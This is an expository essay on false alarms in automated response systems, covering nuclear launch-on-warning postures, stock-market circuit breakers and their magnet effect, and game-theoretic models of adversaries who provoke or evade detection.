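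The vulnerability of command is a more direct objection to Montoya and Kemp's argument. If an attack killed the president and cut the links to the missiles, the surviving weapons might never receive an order. Prompt launch would then add retaliation in real attacks as well as in false alarms. But prompt launch is least likely to work against such an attack, even though that is when leaders have the best reason to try it. A 1981 Pentagon study found it a poor remedy because Soviet submarine missiles could hit American command posts about 3.5 minutes after the first one broke the surface, and no combination of systems and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time.

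In 1979 William Odom, the White House aide from the last section, advised cancelling the option, which planners had recently added to the war plan. He wrote that the warning systems were not good enough and that the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first attack could destroy many of the later warheads. Another official study had already concluded that a president might be able to decide within minutes but should not have to. The option stayed in the plan, and during the 1980s planners expanded it to include bombers and submarine missiles.

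### Forces that can wait

A country can remove most of the deadline by making its weapons and its chain of command survive an attack. Submarines at sea do this for the United States. UNDEF's *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) reports that they carry about 970 of the country's 1,770 deployed warheads, while silo missiles carry 400. If the surviving forces can do what the leaders need, d is small and waiting does little harm, even when the alarm is real.

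The Soviet Union also planned to ride out an attack before retaliating. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that a high-level commission considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but rejected it. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. Soviet radars, all on the country's own territory, could not detect incoming missiles early enough to leave time for a decision. The planners accepted heavy losses. According to one document, only about 15% of mobile launchers were expected to survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

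Soviet procedure divided the response into two steps. In peacetime, the system physically could not carry out a launch order. After a warning, the leaders could send a preliminary command that connected the communication channels but launched nothing. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to launch. The leaders did not need much certainty to take the first step, because it was harmless if the alarm was false.

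A backup system called Perimeter dealt with the danger that the leaders would die while they waited. It used missiles that could transmit the launch order from the air directly to individual silos. The preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to give the order, but only if it detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. A false radar or satellite alarm alone could not meet these conditions.

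According to Podvig, Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed letting Perimeter launch automatically once the conditions were met, but that this mode lacked support and never operated. Someone in the chain of command still had to judge the situation, although popular accounts call the system the "Dead Hand" and describe it as automatic. Podvig does not know how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had, and he warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary and relies heavily on memoirs and interviews.

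According to Podvig, from the early 1980s the Soviet Union prepared to launch during an attack, but only after the first explosions. Bruce Blair, quoted in the last section, argued instead that launch on warning became central to Soviet and later Russian planning. If Podvig is right, Barrett and colleagues' model overstates the Soviet part of the risk, because it assumes that both countries might launch before any warhead has landed.

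### Launch postures in 2025 and 2026

The United States keeps the option of prompt launch. Its last formal nuclear review, in 2022, stated that American forces can withstand an initial attack and that a credible response does not depend on launching early. In 2026 the Pentagon chose a less formal strategy review. Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, who leads the review, wants to put less emphasis on "damage limitation", the plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used. This could affect how other countries respond to false alarms, because Russian or Chinese leaders have more reason to launch at the first warning if they expect an American attack to destroy their missiles.

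Russia's published doctrine now allows for launch on warning. In the 2020 version, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking it or its allies, and a 2024 revision extends this to data showing a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep attackers uncertain, and that Russia probably still follows the old procedures. The doctrine doesn't show whether Russian commanders would prefer launching on warning to waiting.

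China seems to be moving towards launch on warning. Gebara (2026) told Congress of a shift in that direction, despite China's stated policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A country could follow both policies if its warnings were always right, but a false alarm could make it break the pledge without knowing it. Erickson (2025) summarises the Pentagon's findings that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. The Pentagon also believes China has put missiles in more than 100 new silos.

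Those missiles may not be ready to fire. Kristensen (2026) estimates that China keeps most of its warheads in storage and had only about 34 on missiles in January 2026, though the figure is very uncertain. If it is roughly right, most of the missiles in the new silos normally have no warheads, and China could not launch them immediately on warning. Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026) cautions that China's secrecy has led some American officials to assume the worst about its nuclear policies.

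American policy requires human approval for any use of nuclear weapons. Under a fiscal year 2025 law quoted by the Arms Control Association, artificial intelligence should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in informing and executing those decisions. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Podvig believes that Russia's preliminary command requires a call that includes the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, although the present procedure may differ from the Soviet one.

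These commitments don't give the people in charge more time or settle how far software may shape the warnings they receive. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the use of AI in nuclear command systems as an area of growing uncertainty. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* judges that China is unlikely to automate retaliation, but finds Chinese experts optimistic that AI can distinguish real alarms from false ones by combining data from different sensors. If officers saw only the combined result, a software error could look like agreement between satellites and radars. In a similar failure in 1979, NORAD's computers showed the same false attack on several screens.

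## Trading halts and thresholds that people anticipate

Stock traders know how far prices have to fall before an exchange halts trading, and they can sell before that happens. If enough of them do, the rule causes halts that would not otherwise have occurred. Defibrillators don't have this problem, because a heart rhythm does not speed up in anticipation of treatment.

### How automatic halts work

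On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by more than 20%. US exchanges then adopted circuit breakers, rules that stop all trading after a large fall so that frightened investors have time to gather information. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* (Vereckey) describes the current American version, and *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커 발동…올해 들어 8번째* (뉴스토마토, 2026) describes South Korea's. Both versions measure the fall from the previous day's close, as did one that China tried in January 2016.

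| Index | First halt | Later halts |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (United States) | 15 minutes after a 7% fall | Another 15 minutes after 13%, the rest of the day after 20% |
| KOSPI (South Korea) | 20 minutes after an 8% fall | A second halt after 15%, the rest of the day after 20% |
| CSI 300 (China, 2016) | 15 minutes after a 5% move up or down | The rest of the day after a 7% move |

In Korea, the index must stay beyond the threshold for a full minute, so a momentary dip cannot halt the market. Korea also has a milder measure called a sidecar, which suspends only program trading, where computers buy or sell baskets of shares. On the main market, a move of at least 5% in index futures (contracts on the index's future value) triggers a five-minute sidecar.

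American exchanges use price bands for individual stocks. The exchanges average a stock's price over the previous five minutes and forbid trades more than a set percentage above or below that average. The percentage is 5% for most large companies and higher for smaller ones. If the cheapest offer to sell stays at the bottom of the band for 15 seconds, or the highest bid stays at the top, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. A stock that falls slowly can lose a great deal in a day without a pause, because the average falls with it.

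### False alarms from an accurate reading

An exchange can measure an 8% fall almost perfectly, but the purpose of a halt is to interrupt panic or a breakdown in trading. A halt is therefore a false alarm if investors were selling in an orderly way because shares had become less valuable. Exchanges have no agreed way to check whether a halt was correct, whereas doctors can usually check a shock using the defibrillator's recording.

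A quick recovery in prices suggests panic, but good news may have arrived during the halt. Selling that follows bad news is more likely to be orderly, although investors can overreact to real news. Signs that trading had stopped working, such as buyers withdrawing their bids, would be more direct evidence. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the American breaker halted the market four times in ten days, after only one halt since 1988. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold. Judged by whether trading still worked, the four halts were probably false alarms.

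A price trigger also becomes less precise when markets are more volatile. Suppose a panic pushes the index down by more than 8% once in 1,000 trading days, and ordinary daily changes follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of ordinary changes is 2%, ordinary selling causes an 8% fall about once in 32,000 days, and 97% of halts interrupt a panic. If the standard deviation doubles to 4%, ordinary selling causes such a fall once in 44 days, and only about 4% of halts interrupt a panic, even though panics are as common as before. Under the cost rule, halting would then be worthwhile only if it prevented about 23 times as much harm in a panic as it caused in an orderly market. Real prices make large moves more often than a bell curve predicts, so the true change would be less extreme.

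### What a halt costs

A trading halt ends on schedule, but being unable to trade during it can do investors lasting harm. A fund that has to raise cash may miss its deadline. An investor whose broker demands more collateral cannot sell shares to provide it, and may have to sell something else at a poor price. Everyone who wanted to reduce their risk has to wait until trading resumes.

On July 28, 2026, the KOSPI was down 8.02% when trading stopped. 뉴스토마토's *코스피·코스닥, 또 동반 서킷브레이커…이틀째 거래 중단* (2026) gives the full-day fall as 10.84%, so someone who had to wait until the close to sell received about 3% less. Whoever bought those shares also paid about 3% less, so the further fall transferred money from sellers to buyers. The halt harms investors as a group by keeping shares longer with people who are less able to bear the risk.

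The last price before a halt also goes out of date. Other securities whose value depends on the halted shares may continue to trade. Price bands can cause the same problem without a halt, because they forbid trades at prices that new information may justify. In 2026, participants in a roundtable warned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, that bands proposed for round-the-clock trading could leave stocks trading at unrealistic values (Clancy, 2026, *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*).

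### The halts of August 24, 2015

Pausing trading in some securities can make others harder to price. On August 24, 2015, the S&P 500 fell about 5% within minutes of the opening, too little to set off the market-wide breaker. But the price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and funds that day, according to the SEC.

Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which own many shares but trade like a single one. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With many shares paused, dealers couldn't trade them or tell what they were worth, and some stopped bidding for the funds. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly traded about 26% below its previous close, although the index never fell by much more than 5%. Some investors sold at such prices because they had left orders to sell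 automatically if the price dropped.

A price 26% too low is a real malfunction, so a pause in that fund was a correct alarm. But earlier pauses in other securities had contributed to the malfunction. An exchange that assessed each pause separately would credit the later ones with catching a problem and overlook that the earlier ones helped cause it. Exchanges have since changed how paused stocks reopen, and now extend a pause if the waiting orders would produce an extreme price.

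### Cancelling trades afterwards

An exchange can also let trading continue and later cancel trades made at extreme prices. On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, and a few well-known shares traded at a cent. Exchanges afterwards cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, choosing those at prices at least 60% away from the prices just before the collapse.

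Cancelling trades later lets the exchange use more evidence. By the evening it knows which prices recovered, whereas an automatic pause has to begin within seconds. Cancellation also allows people to keep trading at reasonable prices.

However, a trade is hard to undo once someone has relied on it. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $10 during the crash and sells them at $38 as the price recovers, for a profit of $28,000. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader has sold 1,000 shares without owning any. Buying shares at $40 each to cover the sale turns the profit into a loss of $2,000. Traders who expect this will hesitate to buy in a crash, when buyers are most needed.

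The exchanges also chose the 60% limit after the 2010 crash, so nobody could have known during it which trades would be cancelled. Later that year they adopted percentages that traders could look up in advance. This made cancellations predictable, but traders could also see which bargains to avoid.

### Why an approaching halt can speed up selling

Economists use the term "magnet effect" for the tendency of prices to accelerate towards a halt. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, traces the idea to a 1994 model by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam. In that model, some people have to trade for reasons unrelated to what the shares are worth. Without a circuit breaker, they spread their orders over time. With one, they trade sooner when the price is close to the threshold, because a halt could prevent them from trading later.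 Their orders make the price more variable and the halt more likely.

Even a moderate change in behaviour can make halts much more frequent. Suppose the index is one percentage point above the threshold and moves at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points a minute. It has about a 2.5% chance of reaching the threshold within 20 minutes. If nervous traders double the standard deviation, the chance rises to about 26%. A designer who used the lower standard deviation to estimate the number of halts would underestimate it by a factor of about ten.

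Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, model how this happens when investors of all kinds can see the halt coming. They compare a market that has a breaker with one that is otherwise identical. The mechanism has four steps:

1. During a halt, investors have to keep the shares they own, whatever news arrives.
2. Owning shares is therefore riskier when a halt is likely, so many investors want to own fewer of them before it begins.
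3. Someone has to own every share, so the price falls until other investors are willing to take the extra ones.
4. The lower price brings the market closer to the threshold, which makes a halt more likely and gives investors another reason to sell.

Investors who buy shares with borrowed money have a reason to sell before a trading halt. For example, an investor with $100 can borrow another $100 and buy $200 of shares. If the price falls steadily in an open market, the investor can sell some shares along the way and repay part of the loan. If trading halts and the shares reopen at half the price, the investor loses the whole original $100 before being able to sell.

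In the model, a circuit breaker generally lowers share prices. Prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold, and large falls become more likely than large rises. The breaker leaves investors worse off overall when they trade mainly to share risks, because it stops them from doing so, but it can leave them better off when they trade mainly on irrational speculation.

Chen and colleagues then tested these predictions on transactions from 2013 to 2020 in E-mini futures, which closely track the S&P 500. Halts are too rare to study directly, so they measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, trading volume rose, large falls became more likely, and volatility increased, with the fastest increase closest to the threshold.

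These results fit the model but are weaker evidence about the cause. A market that has lost 6% in a day is usually reacting to alarming news, and volatility also rises in falling markets that have no circuit breaker. A stronger test would compare equal falls in markets with and without a breaker.

### Mixed evidence and four days in China

Research on the magnet effect has produced conflicting results. Jian and colleagues cite Berkman and Steenbeek (1998), Hall and Kofman (2001), and Abad and Pascual (2007) as finding no evidence of it, and four other papers as finding some. Most of this work concerns price limits on single securities, and the rules for these vary. In the Spanish market that Abad and Pascual studied, a stock that reaches its limit goes into a short auction, so traders have less reason to hurry than they would if they might have to wait until the next day. Market-wide halts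 differ from single-security limits because they prevent investors from selling one stock to compensate for being unable to sell another. A 2004 study of trading around one such halt, on the New York Stock Exchange in October 1997, found behaviour consistent with a magnet effect.

China's stock market can be compared with and without a circuit breaker. After the CSI 300 index fell 45% between June and August 2015, regulators introduced a breaker on January 1, 2016. On January 4, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and within about six minutes the index was down 7% and the market closed for the day. On January 7, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening. The market reopened at 9:57 and closed again at 9:58. Shares had lost more than 10% in four trading days, and regulators suspended the breaker from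 January 8.

Jian and colleagues studied second-by-second futures prices from these days and from the period before the breaker. As the index approached the threshold, sudden price jumps became significantly more likely, even after adjusting for volatility, recent returns and how easily people could trade. The study found no sign that the price became more likely to fall, or that ordinary volatility rose, during the approach. Traders wanted to fill more orders immediately, but the supply of offers they could accept hardly changed.

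The researchers then looked at a period before the breaker existed when the index had moved far enough to have triggered it. In that period, the distance to the imaginary threshold did not predict jumps. This comparison is better evidence that the breaker itself changed how people traded. Studies may disagree partly because a test that looks only at volatility could miss a magnet effect that takes the form of jumps.

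But the breaker halted trading on only two days, and anything else unusual about those days could have affected the result. Jian and colleagues write that there was no major economic news at the time. That is doubtful, because a survey published on January 4 showed Chinese factories doing poorly, and on January 7 the central bank set a lower official rate for the yuan. The news would not explain why the second halt followed the first so quickly, but the rule might, because once the market reopened, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to stop investors from selling for the rest of the day.

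China chose a narrower threshold than the United States, but Chen told Vereckey that it should have chosen a wider one because its share prices respond to more volatile economic conditions.

### Korea's record year

South Korea's circuit breaker requires a larger market fall than the American one, but it halted trading repeatedly in 2026. According to Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026), the KOSPI halt on July 13 was the seventh of the year and the thirteenth since 2000. More halts followed on July 28 and 29, October 15 and November 6. *미국발 'AI 쇼크' 韓 증시 초토화⋯'검은 금요일' 코스피 5000선 붕괴* (윤, 2026) counts the November halt as the eleventh of the year, which makes it the seventeenth since 2000.

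Reports from the news agency Yonhap give lower counts. The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) calls the November halt the tenth, and The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) calls the July 29 halt the eighth. Yonhap seems to have missed one halt, because 뉴스토마토 had already counted the July 28 halt as the eighth. By early November the breaker had stopped the market eleven times, or on about one trading day in twenty, compared with about one in a thousand between 2000 and 2025.

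Five of the first seven halts came after late May, when leveraged funds tied to Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, the country's two largest chipmakers, began trading. These funds magnify a share's daily gains and losses, which requires them to sell after a fall. Suppose a fund with 100 billion won promises twice the daily change in a share, so it holds 200 billion won of exposure to it. If the share falls 8%, the fund loses 16 billion won. It then has 84 billion won and should hold 168 billion won of exposure, but it still holds 184 billion. It has to sell the extra 16 billion, which may push the price down further.

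Analysts quoted by Financial News also blamed foreign selling, forced sales by investors who had borrowed, and the market's dependence on the two chipmakers. The timing of the halts makes the leveraged funds a plausible cause, but other conditions were changing at the same time.

Prices followed no consistent pattern after the halts. The KOSPI rose the day after nine of the twelve halts before July 13, including a 9.6% gain after the March 4 halt. That is weak evidence that halts calm investors, because a fair coin tossed twelve times would land heads nine or more times about 7% of the time. Prices may also rebound after large falls without any halt. On July 7, the index recovered after the halt to close 4.9% down, but it lost another 5.4% the next day. On July 28, it fell further after the halt, and it set off the breaker again the next day. 문 (2026), in *반도체 투매에 코스피·코스닥 동반 추락···이틀 새 시총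 921조원 증발*, reports that the index closed in the 5,600s on July 29, slightly above the level of about 5,530 at which trading had stopped. Korea's two markets lost 921 trillion won in value over July 28 and 29.

The October halt also affected KOSDAQ, the smaller of the two markets. The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026) reports that KOSDAQ was up 5.27% the next afternoon, after rising so fast that the exchange suspended program trading again.

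The November halt shows how difficult it is to identify a false alarm. The Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections had raised fears of slower data-centre construction, and American technology shares fell sharply overnight. The KOSPI opened 2.24% down and halted three minutes later at 4,911.91 (서울신문, *코스피, 개장 3분만에 ‘서킷브레이커’…8%대 하락*, 2026). By early afternoon it was above 5,100 (이, *코스피, 서킷브레이커 발동 후 5100선 회복…코스닥도 낙폭 축소*, 2026). The overnight news gave investors a reason to sell, which suggests the halt was a false alarm, but the recovery of almost 4% suggests that some of the selling was panic.

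Sidecars became even more common. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, counted 43 on the KOSPI by July 30, compared with 26 during the 2008 financial crisis. Industry officials questioned whether they worked, since prices often kept falling until the full breaker stopped trading. 서 (2026), in the September column *잦아진 사이드카, '비상벨'의 신뢰를 되살릴 때다*, put the total for both markets at 77, or about one every two days, and warned that investors would come to treat them as everyday noise. On November 6 the exchange used the milder measure after the harsher one, suspending program selling at about 9:34 a.m., roughly 11 minutes after the full halt had ended.

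The exchange kept its main rule despite this record. In November, as in July, an 8% fall stopped trading for 20 minutes. Earlier halts may have helped cause later ones if investors learned to sell before a halt. The number of halts alone cannot show this, because more volatile prices would also have produced more halts at the same threshold.

### Setting a threshold that changes behaviour

A designer normally chooses a threshold by replaying past prices and counting the halts that each candidate would have caused. This assumes that people would have traded the same way with the rule in place. But when China introduced a breaker in 2016 that halted trading after a 5% fall, an investor facing a 4% fall had a reason to sell immediately that didn't exist when the earlier prices were recorded. A replay can therefore underestimate the number of halts, and the error is likely to be worse for a narrow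 threshold because the market spends more time near it.

Investors would have less reason to sell early if being caught in a halt did them less harm. A short pause that ends in an auction reduces the harm, and so does a wide gap between the threshold for the first halt and the threshold for closing the market for the day. That gap was two percentage points in China and is 13 in the United States, where there is also a second 15-minute halt between the two.

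Chen recommends setting the threshold in relation to the volatility that economic news would normally cause. In Korea, that would have meant a wider threshold as 2026 went on. The measure of volatility has to exclude the current day, because a panic increases volatility and would otherwise widen the threshold so much that prices would not reach it. Even a measure based on recent weeks could include earlier panics.

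He also advises regulators not to rely on price alone and to look for direct signs that trading has broken down. A rule that required both a large fall and a shortage of buyers would not halt trading during some orderly falls. But buyers who expect a halt may withdraw their bids, creating the shortage that the rule requires. Keeping the threshold secret would make it harder to time a sale or deliberately push prices past the threshold, but investors who did not know where it was might start selling earlier.

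Designers therefore need to check a threshold again after they introduce it. They can compare trading near the threshold with trading after equally large falls when no halt was possible, as Jian and colleagues did. This is better than counting halts, because the number of halts depends on the news as well as on how traders respond to the rule. If designers then move the threshold, traders will adjust to the new one, and data from before the move will no longer describe how they behave.

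## Opponents who provoke false alarms

Traders who sell ahead of a trading halt make the halt more likely, but few of them want it to happen. Attackers and smugglers choose whether to pose a threat at all based on how the responder behaves. Some opponents also set off alarms to provoke the response.

### A base rate that someone chooses

This example returns to the parcel machine without a store, with C at 40, L at 95 and an action threshold of 0.30. The detector has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.01. A sender gains 30 if a dangerous parcel arrives and loses 70 if the machine destroys it.

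If the machine destroyed every parcel that raised an alarm, it would catch nine dangerous parcels in ten, and sending them would not be worthwhile. Senders would stop sending dangerous parcels, every alarm would be false, and the machine would do better to ignore them all. Senders would then start again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which senders send dangerous parcels some of the time, the machine destroys flagged parcels some of the time, and neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

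The machine has no reason to prefer responding or ignoring only if both have the same expected cost. By the cost rule, this happens when the precision of the alarms equals the action threshold, C ÷ (C + L). Rewriting precision in terms of the base rate gives

odds of attack = (false alarm rate × C) ÷ (hit rate × L)

With these figures, the odds are 0.4 ÷ 85.5, so about 0.5% of parcels are dangerous. Senders are indifferent when the machine responds to one alarm in three and so destroys 30% of dangerous parcels. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same formula for inspectors who check whether a country is obeying an arms-control treaty.

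Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's costs. If the sender's penalty doubled to 140, the machine would need to respond to only about one alarm in five, but the number of dangerous parcels would stay the same. A better detector does reduce the number of attacks. The table shows what happens to 100,000 parcels when engineers cut the false alarm rate tenfold.

| False alarm rate | Dangerous parcels | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
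|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 466 | 419 | 995 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 47 | 42 | 100 | 30% |

If the number of dangerous parcels had stayed the same, the better detector would have raised precision to about 81%. At that precision the machine would have responded to every alarm, so senders sent fewer dangerous parcels until precision fell back to 30%. The new detector prevented 90% of the attacks, but a manager who judged it by its precision would think it had achieved nothing.

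This result requires enough potential attackers. If fewer than 0.5% of parcels came from people who would ever send a dangerous one, precision would stay below 30% even if all those parcels were dangerous, and the machine should ignore the original detector's alarms. The result also requires attackers to have some idea of how good the detector is.

Avenhaus compares a simpler version of the game with ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. In equilibrium, just enough passengers travel without a ticket for their fines to cover the cost of the inspectors. The share of passengers checked in Munich was close to the model's prediction, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors and avoided them. The model assumes that inspections are random, so it fails when opponents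 can anticipate them.

### When a detector makes attacks more common

In the mixed equilibrium, the defender does no better by responding than by ignoring every alarm. A better detector therefore helps only by making attacks rarer. *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) applies this reasoning to a firm that can pay staff to check a user's activity for signs of hacking. It compares checking users at random with using an intrusion detection system to guide the checks.

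Suppose a check is worth its cost to a firm when the probability of hacking is at least 1%, and hackers stop when the firm checks at least half of all intrusions. Without a detection system, hackers attack until 1% of users are hacking. With a system that has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the firm can deter hackers by checking only some of the alarms, and the share of users who are hacking falls to about 0.01%.

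If hackers stop only when the firm checks 95% of intrusions, the detection system increases hacking. Checking every alarm would still miss the 10% of intrusions that raise none, so the firm also has to check some users who have not raised an alarm. But the lack of an alarm is evidence that a user is honest, so these checks become worthwhile only once about 9% of users are hacking, nine times as many as without the system.

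The three researchers' 2005 paper, *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, concludes that a system has positive value only if its hit rate exceeds a critical level, which depends on what hackers gain and risk. The value comes from deterring hackers through better detection. A firm that configures the system for the hackers it faces is never worse off than without one. In the example, the firm could lower the cut-off until the hit rate passed 95%, but this would cause more false alarms.

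Both papers are theoretical, and the alarms in the model go to staff, as in Axelsson's analysis. The game applies to an autonomous responder if the harm from a wrongful response replaces the cost of a check. Estimating what hackers gain is harder, because Cavusoglu and colleagues assume that hackers are motivated more by curiosity, status or politics than by money.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) extends the game to a country that faces several possible cyberattackers and may retaliate without being sure which one is guilty. The paper proves that reducing false alarms never leads to more attacks, though other improvements in the evidence can.

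In one example with a single opponent, the defender retaliates only when it is at least 50% sure of an attack. Suspicious traffic appears in three quarters of attacks and in one quarter of harmless cases, and the opponent attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. Analysts then discover a piece of code that appears in a quarter of attacks and never otherwise. The code is too rare to deter the opponent by itself. Only half of attacks produce suspicious traffic without the code, so such traffic is now weaker evidence and the defender retaliates after it less often. The opponent responds by attacking at a third of its opportunities.

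Baliga and colleagues also found that a milder form of retaliation can weaken deterrence, because an uncertain defender may choose it over a harsher one that attackers fear more. A graduated response to an intelligent opponent can therefore encourage attacks. The risk is smaller when the mild step still denies the attacker any gain, as isolating a compromised computer often does.

### Opponents who want the response

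An opponent may gain more from a response than from an attack. A rival that provokes a shop's security system into blocking customers can benefit without breaking in. A flood of false alarms can exhaust reviewers, so that a real attack waits in a queue or the staff switch the responder off. An opponent can also direct the response at someone else. American officials say Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. In Baliga and colleagues' model, attackers prefer to imitate a party that is already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to recognise.

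When an opponent can provoke false alarms, the false alarm rate depends on the opponent as well as the detector. Suppose the parcel machine gets 10 true alarms and 20 ordinary false ones a month. Its precision is 33%, just above its threshold of 30%. If an opponent adds five convincing false alarms a month, precision falls to 29%, and the machine should stop responding to this kind of alarm. The opponent benefits either way, from wrongful responses if the machine continues and from unanswered attacks if it stops.

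Opponents can also choose the victim. A wrongful block may do little harm on average because most blocked addresses belong to people who hardly notice, but an opponent will pick an address whose blocking does great damage. Designers should therefore set C by the worst harm an opponent could arrange. Mild responses need protection too, since their low thresholds make them the easiest to provoke.

In October 2024, an attacker sent traffic that falsely appeared to come from servers in Tor, a volunteer-run network for using the internet anonymously. The traffic looked like the start of an attack, so it triggered automated complaints to the companies that connect those servers to the internet, and some servers went offline, according to SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network*. The complaints looked like independent evidence because they came from many places, but they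 all had the same cause.

*Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) reports that investigators found the source and shut it down on November 7, and that Tor's users noticed no effect. Gus, who leads the Tor Project's community team, wrote on a mailing list that only a few servers had temporarily gone offline. In *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*, another contributor replied to Gus (2024) that they expected mistaken complaints to cause trouble for several more days while companies worked through them.

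The companies responded differently. One volunteer quoted by GEorg (2024) described answering four complaints with an explanation, after which the company closed them without further action. In a forum thread also called *Defending the Tor network*, another volunteer wrote that one company had asked questions first, while a different one had shut down a server immediately. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that a short pause to hear from the accused could have prevented some of the harm with little downside.

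### Limiting what a provocateur can gain

The most direct defence is to verify the source before acting against it. A responder should give little weight to a sender's name or address that anyone could forge, and more to evidence that only the real sender could produce. Internet providers can refuse traffic with a source address from outside the customer's network. Active Countermeasures' *TOR Network DOS Attack* notes that a technical standard recommended this in 1998 and that some providers still did not do it 26 years later. A responder therefore cannot assume that the provider has checked the address.

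Verifying the source of traffic does not help if an attacker has taken over an innocent person's computer, because the traffic does come from that computer. Blocking only the suspicious connection then limits the damage. Designers can also exempt essential addresses from automatic blocking, but an attacker who takes over one of those addresses will not be blocked automatically.

A cap on responses limits the total harm even when every other defence fails. Suppose an opponent makes 1,000 harmless parcels look dangerous in an hour. Destroying them all would cause a loss of 40,000 units, but a cap of 20 an hour would limit the loss to 800. The cap is worthwhile unless it lets through more than about 410 dangerous parcels that the machine would otherwise have destroyed.

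However, an opponent can use up the cap and then attack. If 199 false alarms and one real one arrive in an hour, and the machine responds to 20 at random, it has a 10% chance of stopping the real threat. If it responds in order of arrival, the chance may be zero. Ranking alarms by the strength of the evidence helps only if the opponent cannot fake strong evidence. Separate caps for each customer or type of alarm make it harder for one source to use up all the responses.

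Designers also have to decide what the responder does after it reaches its cap. It could put further cases on a reversible hold if there is room, or call a person, since a sudden burst of alarms means either a large attack or a provocation. The cap should be no higher than the number of mistakes staff can repair in the same period. If more real attacks than that can arrive in one period, the responder needs a safer action for the attacks above the cap.

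### Secret and random thresholds

When opponents know a fixed threshold, they can stay just below it. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, give the example of an attacker guessing passwords. A high limit on login attempts lets the attacker guess quickly, while a low one flags many people who have forgotten their passwords. If the defender picks the limit at random, the attacker has to guess more slowly to have a good chance of avoiding detection.

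In a simple case that Lisý and colleagues use for a proof, a defender who uses the threshold that is best against non-adaptive attackers loses 2.5 units when attackers adapt. With the strictest threshold, which flags everything, the loss is 1. The best random mixture of thresholds deters the attack altogether, and the loss is about 0.78. This works even if the attacker knows the probabilities, as long as the result of each draw stays secret.

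In the model in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016), the defender has to randomise, and should set thresholds on how much an action would benefit an attacker. The attacker's best strategy is to imitate ordinary users, choosing whichever of their usual actions benefits the attacker most. A detector that looks only for unusual behaviour would miss many of these attacks.

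Randomising may help less in practice. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* notes that studies of image recognition and similar tasks disagree about whether randomised classifiers resist manipulation better than fixed ones. Calculating the best mixture can also be very hard in a large network, as *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) proves for its model.

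Random treatment is also hard to justify to the people it affects. Two customers may do the same thing, and only one loses access. This matters little if the random step is an extra identity check that takes a few seconds. For a harsh or irreversible action, it would be fairer to randomise who gets a closer review and to act only on the findings.

Keeping a fixed threshold secret avoids this unequal treatment, but attackers may discover the threshold. They can learn from experience what triggers a response, and may be able to run a copy of a commercial detector. Designers should therefore check that the system would still be acceptable if its threshold became public.

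### The case for publishing

Secrecy also weakens deterrence, because a threat can only deter people who know about it. Avenhaus considers an inspector who announces in advance how many false alarms they will accept. If that number is high enough to make detection likely, and the announcement is credible, the other side obeys the rules. Von Stengel (2016) shows in *Recursive inspection games* that announcing a random inspection schedule has the same effect as long as inspections remain, even though the schedule is no stricter than before.

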